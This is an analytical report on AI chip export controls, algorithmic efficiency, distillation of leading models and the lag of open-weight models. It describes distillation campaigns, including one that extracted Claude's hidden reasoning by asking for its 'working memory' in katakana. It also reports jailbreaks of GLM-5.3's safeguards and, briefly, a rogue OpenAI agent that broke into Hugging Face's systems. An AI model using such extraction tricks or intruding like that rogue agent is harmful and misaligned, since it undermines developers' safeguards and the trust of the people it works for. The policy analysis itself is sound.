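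Some intelligence work needs little compute, and some needs a lot. Ukraine's Zvook network listens for drones and missiles with microphones and a shoebox-sized computer at each station. A station costs about $500, and CSIS puts the network's false alarms at 1.6 per cent. But the defence ministry's video analysis takes so much computing that the team runs part of it only on the footage people find hardest to read, and more chips would let them analyse more.

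### Would smarter drones favour rich states?

Carnegie AI Safety, a student group at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the advantage of the weak may not last. It says the next step is a drone with a small onboard language model that directs the vision and flight software and carries out a whole mission. One person could command a swarm in ordinary language. Poor states could afford the model, but it would need good information about the battlefield to make good decisions. The United States and China have the satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply this. Maven alone drew on 179 live data feeds in 2024. With that information, a drone already overhead could strike within minutes of a sighting, while today's process may take hours.

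The argument is plausible about sensors, but it gives little support to chip controls because the scarce resource it describes is data. States other than superpowers also have data. Ukraine's military, for example, collects tens of terabytes a day and buys commercial satellite images. A drone that depends on outside information also needs a radio or optical link, which brings back the weakness that onboard guidance was meant to remove.

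The technology isn't ready either. Steckler reports that the best object detectors that run on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions, and that reasoning models on drones take far too long to decide. Systems that combine vision with language are still mostly limited to simulations and demonstrations. There may be exceptions. In CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar discusses her claim that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

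Some of the demand for better models comes from armies that want to avoid hitting the wrong targets. Telling a soldier from a civilian, or a working tank from a burnt-out one, takes a more capable model than following a shape does. Choussat works at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and points out in *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* (2026) that attackers willing to kill indiscriminately don't have to wait for that ability. A shortage of compute could therefore hold back an army that tries to obey the laws of war more than a terrorist group, which is the opposite of what nonproliferation is meant to do.

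The first premise is false for guidance and recognition, but it holds better for cyber operations and for work that depends on many copies of a strong model. The table sorts the main uses by how much compute they need. Its figure for targeting is the rough estimate above.

| Military use | Compute needed | Can chip controls reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to a target the pilot chose | One small board per drone | No |
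| Detecting drones by sound | A shoebox-sized computer per station | No |
| Recognising vehicles or ship parts in pictures | Very little to train; a small chip to run | No |
| Analysing many video feeds at once | Servers, in proportion to the footage | Yes, but they limit only the volume |
| Processing thousands of targets a day with a language model | Perhaps 30 to 3,000 data-centre chips | Yes for armed groups and some small states; hardly for China |
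| Searching large programs for flaws with many AI agents | Grows with the number of copies | Yes, but they limit scale rather than access |
| Training a leading general model | Tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months | Yes, most directly |

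## How cheaply can a follower reproduce a leading model?

Training a leading general model takes tens of thousands of chips, but a developer willing to wait can reach the same ability with far fewer. Researchers keep finding better training methods, and chip makers sell more computing for the same money each year. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, so it doesn't have to work everything out itself.

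### The falling cost of a fixed ability

"Algorithmic progress" is the usual name for getting the same ability out of less training compute, though much of it may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If the first developer needed *C₀* operations and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year, a follower who starts *t* years later needs

$$C(t) = C_0 / r^t$$

Suppose a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The requirement drops to a hundredth of that after 4.2 years if *r* is 3, or after 1.1 years if *r* is 60. The original run would need about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, assuming each runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed, and would draw about 36 megawatts. Inspectors would struggle to find a run a hundredth that size, which would need 290 chips and about a third of a megawatt.

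The dollar cost falls slightly faster than the amount of computing needed, because computing per dollar also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that improvement at about 1.3-fold a year. With *r* at 3, the dollar cost falls 3.9-fold a year and reaches a hundredth of its original level after 3.4 years.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Nobody has measured *r* well. Ho and colleagues produced the most widely used figure by fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, or falls slightly less than threefold a year, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

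Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) gets much higher numbers with a simpler method. The company Artificial Analysis scores models on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, Scher picked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, and drew a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

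The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some rest on only two models. One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training, so later models could beat them easily. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, so the median is the more robust figure. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

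Extrapolating from a few models can also give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns. Its main estimate, from a statistical model, is sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published figures and settles on tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

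Some of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counts. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Scher's figures include some of the gains from post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason. They also include models that learned from stronger ones. Scher's figures are therefore more relevant to nonproliferation, since a government worried about a follower doesn't care which method the follower used. But they probably overstate what followers could do without access to the leading model's answers. Developers have also become better at training for the benchmarks themselves, which exaggerates the gains.

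A deeper problem with treating *r* as a yearly rate is that much of the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older kinds of model with and without particular improvements, and traced most of the gain to two changes. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. The Transformer's benefit grew with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Tadepalli calculates that improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale added up to only about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9 per cent a year.

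If that is right, much of the measured progress came from growing budgets rather than the passing of time, and a follower who just waits can't count on the requirement falling. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. They also did not test the effect of better data or post-training, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so efficiency gains of tenfold a year would imply a million-fold gain between two models whose designs are not that different.

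| Estimate | What it is based on | Annual fall in compute | Years to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, on gains that don't depend on scale | Retraining older designs | 1.1-fold | 51 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | One author's judgement of the literature | 10-fold | 2.0 |
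| Scher, median | Lines through the most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | The same lines | About 60-fold | 1.1 |

A planner could reasonably assume two years for a hundredfold fall, and should have something ready in case it takes one.

### What users pay

Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on guesses about training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices companies charged for running models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used to complete a benchmark, because a model with a low price per token may use many tokens. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the most cost-effective models.

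Competition explains part of the drop in price. To exclude its effect, Gundlach's team looked at open-weight models, which sell for little more than the cost of computing because any company can host them. After the team also adjusted for cheaper hardware, prices still fell about threefold a year. This is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, although theirs is for training models rather than running them.

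By contrast, running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the leading models' measured improvement was associated with higher spending per run.

### Does the follower ever catch up?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling costs don't remove the leader's advantage. They distinguish an "access effect", by which more developers can afford a given performance, from a "performance effect", by which every developer gets more from the same budget. In their model, a developer's investment *i* buys computing at the current price of hardware, *f_h*, and the current algorithms, *f_a*, turn the computing into performance *p*:

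$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Better hardware or algorithms raise *p* for everyone, so the developer with the largest investment still leads. If a leader has 10²⁶ FLOP, a follower has 10²⁴ and *r* is 3, the follower can train the leader's original model after 4.2 years. By then the leader can do as much with 10²⁶ FLOP as it could have done with 10²⁸ at the start, so the gap is still a hundredfold.

Leaders' compute budgets also grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has risen about fivefold a year. At that pace, the leader's budget would grow 850-fold over the same 4.2 years, and the gap would widen from a hundredfold to 85,000-fold.

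Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders, who could then prepare before others catch up. A leader might, for example, find and patch software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. But they warn that a better model may be little help where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology. They also note that performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more spending can no longer produce a meaningful lead in that task.

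Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn the remark about ceilings into a general result. They compare a "meek" developer, whose budget stays fixed, with a leader whose budget grows exponentially. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*. For a performance measure *P*, the gap closes in the long run if

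$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0$$

Any measure with an upper limit meets this condition, because both developers eventually approach the limit. A measure without an upper limit meets it only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. On other measures the gap persists, and on many it keeps growing.

Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose the leader's model gets one step in a thousand wrong and the follower's gets one in a hundred wrong. They complete a ten-step task about 99 and 90 per cent of the time, and the longest tasks they can finish half the time are about 690 and 69 steps. If both cut their errors tenfold, their success rates on the ten-step task rise to about 99.9 and 99 per cent, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The longest tasks they can finish half the time grow to about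 6,900 and 690 steps, so the gap on that measure becomes ten times wider.

Guiding a novice through a known procedure for making a pathogen is like the short task, so the follower eventually gains the ability to do it. Breaking into a well-defended network means competing against defenders who are also improving, so a lead may stay valuable. Fogelson's team conclude that compute controls can sustain a gap in abilities that have no ceiling, but can only delay a rival from reaching the ceiling in those that have one.

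The theorem doesn't specify how many years the delay lasts. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap on a bounded measure first widens and then closes, and that it may take a long time to close. They also assume that followers share in algorithmic progress. A leader that kept its methods secret would slow followers down, but some progress would still reach them unless every leader did the same.

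### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation lets a follower skip some of the waiting. The follower uses many prompts to collect answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 40 per cent fewer weights and 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which a follower doesn't have to supply when the teacher is a rival's model.

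Early attempts to copy ChatGPT this way were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged the copies as good as the original. But on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without most of its knowledge. The researchers advised developers to build better base models rather than imitate proprietary ones.

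Reasoning models made distillation much more useful. These models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. A student that sees the steps can learn how the teacher breaks a problem down and where it checks its work. In mathematics and programming, the follower can also discard every example that ends in a wrong answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, demonstrated this in its 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. It trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on examples generated by R1, and the student solved 72.6 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. The same base model solved 47 per cent after DeepSeek trained it by trial and error without a teacher.

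This is consistent with the 2023 result. By 2025 the students were stronger base models that had already learned a good deal of mathematics and mainly needed training in how to use it. Distillation still works poorly for supplying knowledge that the student lacks.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this and hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories bought access from resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's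 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to supply scores for trial-and-error training. Such grading lets a student model practise on problems whose answers a computer can't check automatically.

Anthropic described larger campaigns in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, gives a total of almost 200 million exchanges over five campaigns. Claude normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning.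 One distiller got around this by asking it to act as a translator and write its "working memory" in katakana, a Japanese script.

These figures come from the accuser, Anthropic, which competes with the firms it names and supports export controls, so it has reasons to credit their progress to copying. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. During peer review of the R1 paper for *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which may contain text that other AI systems wrote.

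Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't measure how much the student models improved. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3 and far too little to replace pre-training. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach its smaller models to reason, so MiniMax and Moonshot had more than enough for that. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are too few to explain much of its success, unless they were unusually valuable.

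At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the 32 billion tokens would cost about half a million dollars. Training a V3-sized student on them once would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a day on 200 H100s. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. These figures weaken that argument. The follower needs chips to build a good base model and for trial-and-error training, but the leader's data centres generate the answers.

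Anthropic also worries that distillation copies abilities without their safeguards. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. A student model can learn those skills without learning when its teacher refuses to use them.

### Can the leader stop it?

In October Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. In November OpenAI reported that attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning in internal tests succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

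The companies also tightened access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, effective 12 November. OpenAI began screening outside services that give their users direct access to its models on 20 November.

Hiding the reasoning removes the most useful training data, and the drop in OpenAI's tests is large. But those tests cover only the attacks that OpenAI thought of, and MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that distillers adapt fast. A company that sells a model also has to show customers its finished answers, and some of these, such as working code, are good training data even without the reasoning. To protect a model completely, the company would have to keep it off the market and lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

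It is too early to tell how much the defences slow followers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model, expected in November, may slip to 2027 and that Moonshot may double the time between major releases. Both companies also face tighter limits on chips, so it would be unclear which measure caused a delay. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, which hints at the value of distillation.

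### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

DeepSeek's R1 became the best-known example of cheap imitation in January 2025, when it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, introduced a few months earlier. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) puts R1's training cost at under $6 million and compares this with a forecast that leading models would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. By this comparison, DeepSeek spent about a thousandth as much, which Grogan treats as proof that huge training budgets were never necessary.

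The figure is for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) says the whole of the model's final training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000, so the final runs for both models add up to slightly less than $6 million.

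The report says that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. A laboratory may train many small models, and abandon some large ones, before it knows which run is worth paying for. The sum also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek also needed a cluster of 2,048 chips to train V3. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $61 million to buy, before networking and a building. Rent is a fair way to charge one run for its share of the hardware, but it understates what a follower needs if nobody will rent chips to it.

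Grogan's comparison is also lopsided because one side is a finished training run and the other is a forecast for future models. GPT-4 is a better comparison. It came out 21 months before V3, and Grogan cites estimates of $60 million to $100 million for its training, or 11 to 18 times V3's figure. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, six times as much. A sixfold fall in training compute over 21 months is an *r* of about 2.8, in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true rate was higher, but V3's efficiency doesn't need an extraordinary explanation.

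DeepSeek also saved money by following other laboratories, which had already published the Transformer and the scaling laws. OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but o1 showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort. DeepSeek also did good engineering of its own, including using lower-precision arithmetic, which gets more computation out of each chip.

DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so anyone who came after it could pay even less. R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits in the memory of nine H100s.

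## How far behind are open-weight models, and who copies whom?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that DeepSeek published R1's weights 130 days after a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) first reached R1's score. By the same method, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other researchers estimate gaps of up to eight months, partly because they measure different things.

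### Measuring the lag

Raschka uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis built to compare models over long periods. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

The measured lag depends heavily on the day the count stops. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, dates the model's first appearance to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it. That was 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, day 64. The lag then grew to 93 days only because no better open-weight model came out.

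Epoch AI deals with this by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag was four months. This is a generous test. When they required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. Their earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

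Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from a different kind of data. The research organisation METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Mozilla fitted trends to these estimates and found that closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models do. In the fitted trends, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the average lag Epoch AI estimated grew between its two studies, so the fit probably describes the recent past better than it predicts the future.

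The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of other people's research, puts the lag at less than a year. This estimate is vague but consistent with all of these figures.

Researchers measure hacking ability separately because governments worry about it most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index built only from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leaders scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, between five and six months after GPT-5.4, the model it had just overtaken.

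The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and one released just under seven months before it on the networks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has narrowed.

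| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | The best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Several | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
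| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 |

### Why the figures disagree

The estimated lag can depend on the benchmark, even for a single model. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its short hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it across a wider range of abilities and put it about eight months behind.

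Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, is a more extreme case. Raschka's index puts it 71 days behind at release. GPT-4o had been out for 71 days by then, so by his index Llama had caught up with OpenAI's best model. The research firm SemiAnalysis used a composite of four benchmarks, by which Llama had only caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the same measure, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

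Artificial Analysis's own figures also conflict, in a sense. On its Intelligence Index, which it revises as new tests appear, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October. Willison points out that this put it ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both on 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Someone using that index could reasonably have said open models had almost caught up.

A second source of error is that developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and tune their models for that kind of question, which makes followers look better than they are. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suspects this tuning is why. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on its own test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. When Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its staff's work, the leading closed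 models did best on the well-defined ones, such as coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart write that open-weight models struggled even with those.

A smaller error runs in the other direction. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adjust their tools or instructions to improve their performance.

The third problem is that most of these comparisons leave out the models that leading laboratories haven't released, which include some of their best. Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge this. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of important software. The lag behind the best public model is the right measure for an ordinary company that wants to know when criminals will have the tools it has. Governments comparing their strength would need the lag behind the best model in existence, which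 is probably longer.

All these figures also give only the age of the closed model that today's best open model has matched, but the next gap could take more or less time to close. AISI made this point about Mythos Preview, which was a much bigger jump in hacking ability than usual, and later tests show how hard the next gap is to predict. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

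The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness. That is plausible, since a closed model that refuses to write attacks gives a copier few examples to learn from. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, released only weeks later, could build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's tests support their finding. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six versions of Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 per version.

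Zhipu's explanation for the improvement, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen, is that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models. Both may be true, and in either case the improvement did not require training a new base model, which is the stage that uses the most chips.

For general ability, three to eight months seems a fair range. The upper half is safer for tasks unlike the public tests.

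### What comes with the download

Kimi K3 illustrates what publishing a model's weights changes. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. They fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. At four bits each they fill 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an external drive that anyone can buy.

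Running the model is harder than storing it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the four-bit version needs at least 18 of them to hold its weights, plus memory for the text it is processing. Servers usually hold eight, so a user would need three servers, with 24 chips in total. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier for DeepSeek, the chips would cost $720,000. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1,150 a day. A hobbyist can't easily afford this, but a small company or a criminal gang could.

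In return, the user gets a model that nobody else can watch or switch off. AISI says the developer of a closed model can limit misuse by monitoring conversations, banning customers, fixing holes in its safeguards, and withdrawing the model. A developer who publishes a model permanently gives up all of these controls, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. AISI and CAISI found that K3 attempted attacks even with its safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

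Legitimate users value the same control. They can keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it not changing unless they change it. Baptista and Chen report, for example, that in July 2026 the American start-up Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems.

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't give the user the means of making the next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. The user also doesn't receive what the developer learns from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead in areas where they can train directly on users' feedback.

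It doesn't include scale either, and chips still matter for scale. AISI's main simulated network has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. If K3 uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight, and each H100 runs at a fifth of its peak speed, the 24 chips would process about 24,000 tokens a second and finish around 20 attempts a day. At K3's success rate, about two of those would succeed. A gang would need about 1,200 chips to make a thousand attempts a day, which would cost $36 million to buy or $58,000 a day to rent.

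These numbers are rough. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and the simulated network had no defenders. But 24 chips are enough to have the capability, and going from 24 to 1,200 only adds more of it. Chip controls can only really limit how much of the capability someone has.

Users who don't need secrecy can pay a company to run the model instead of using their own hardware. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they roughly matched. A hosting company can monitor its customers and cut them off, which restores some of the control lost by publishing the weights, but it can't do this to someone who runs the model elsewhere.

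### Chinese methods in American models

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important releases, and all eleven between December 2024 and August 2026 are Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss. Yet Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so if ideas followed computing capacity, they would mostly flow from the United States to China.

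The best-documented flow in the other direction is a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). When a developer trains a model by trial and error, it needs to know whether an answer was better than the model usually manages on that question. The standard method trains a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate this. GRPO does without the second network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's score *r* is compared with the rest of the group:

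$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Dropping the second network saves memory and computation, which gives a laboratory short of chips a good reason to invent such a method.

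American developers quickly adopted GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, says in its Olmo 3 technical report (2025) that its trial-and-error training builds on GRPO and on refinements from ByteDance. Nvidia, which had no shortage of chips, used this Chinese method and also distilled a Chinese model. According to its *Llama-Nemotron* paper (2025), the company compressed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained it on reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, and then improved it with GRPO. The resulting model beat R1 on graduate-level science questions and ran on a single server with eight H100s.

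Some ideas have gone from the United States to China and back. The American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, a way of adjusting a network's weights during training, in 2024. Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) showed how to make it work on large models and reported that it needed about half the computing of the usual method. The American start-up Arcee AI then used Muon to train Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights. Trinity Large also uses gated attention, a design feature that Alibaba's researchers had studied in detail. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) dates the model's release to January 2026.

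Reverse diffusion is the spread of methods from an actor with little compute to one with much, so not all of this borrowing counts. Nvidia's is a clear example. Arcee and the Allen Institute are small, and both almost certainly have fewer chips than Alibaba. When they borrow from Chinese companies, the method moves to a country with more compute but to a laboratory with less.

The record is also lopsided, because Chinese laboratories publish their methods and the leading American ones mostly don't. If OpenAI or Anthropic had adopted GRPO, or had invented something similar a year before DeepSeek did, outsiders might not know. OpenAI was selling a reasoning model four months before R1 appeared, so it must have had some method that worked. A count of published borrowings therefore exaggerates China's share of the invention.

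### American products on Chinese weights

Companies have copied the models themselves more openly. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Microsoft released a similar version in April. In October, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

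In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor acknowledged this after users noticed. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the Chinese base. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the executive's figure is taken literally, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as Moonshot had used. Cursor avoided the cost of training a base model and used its own compute to make K2.5 better at programming.

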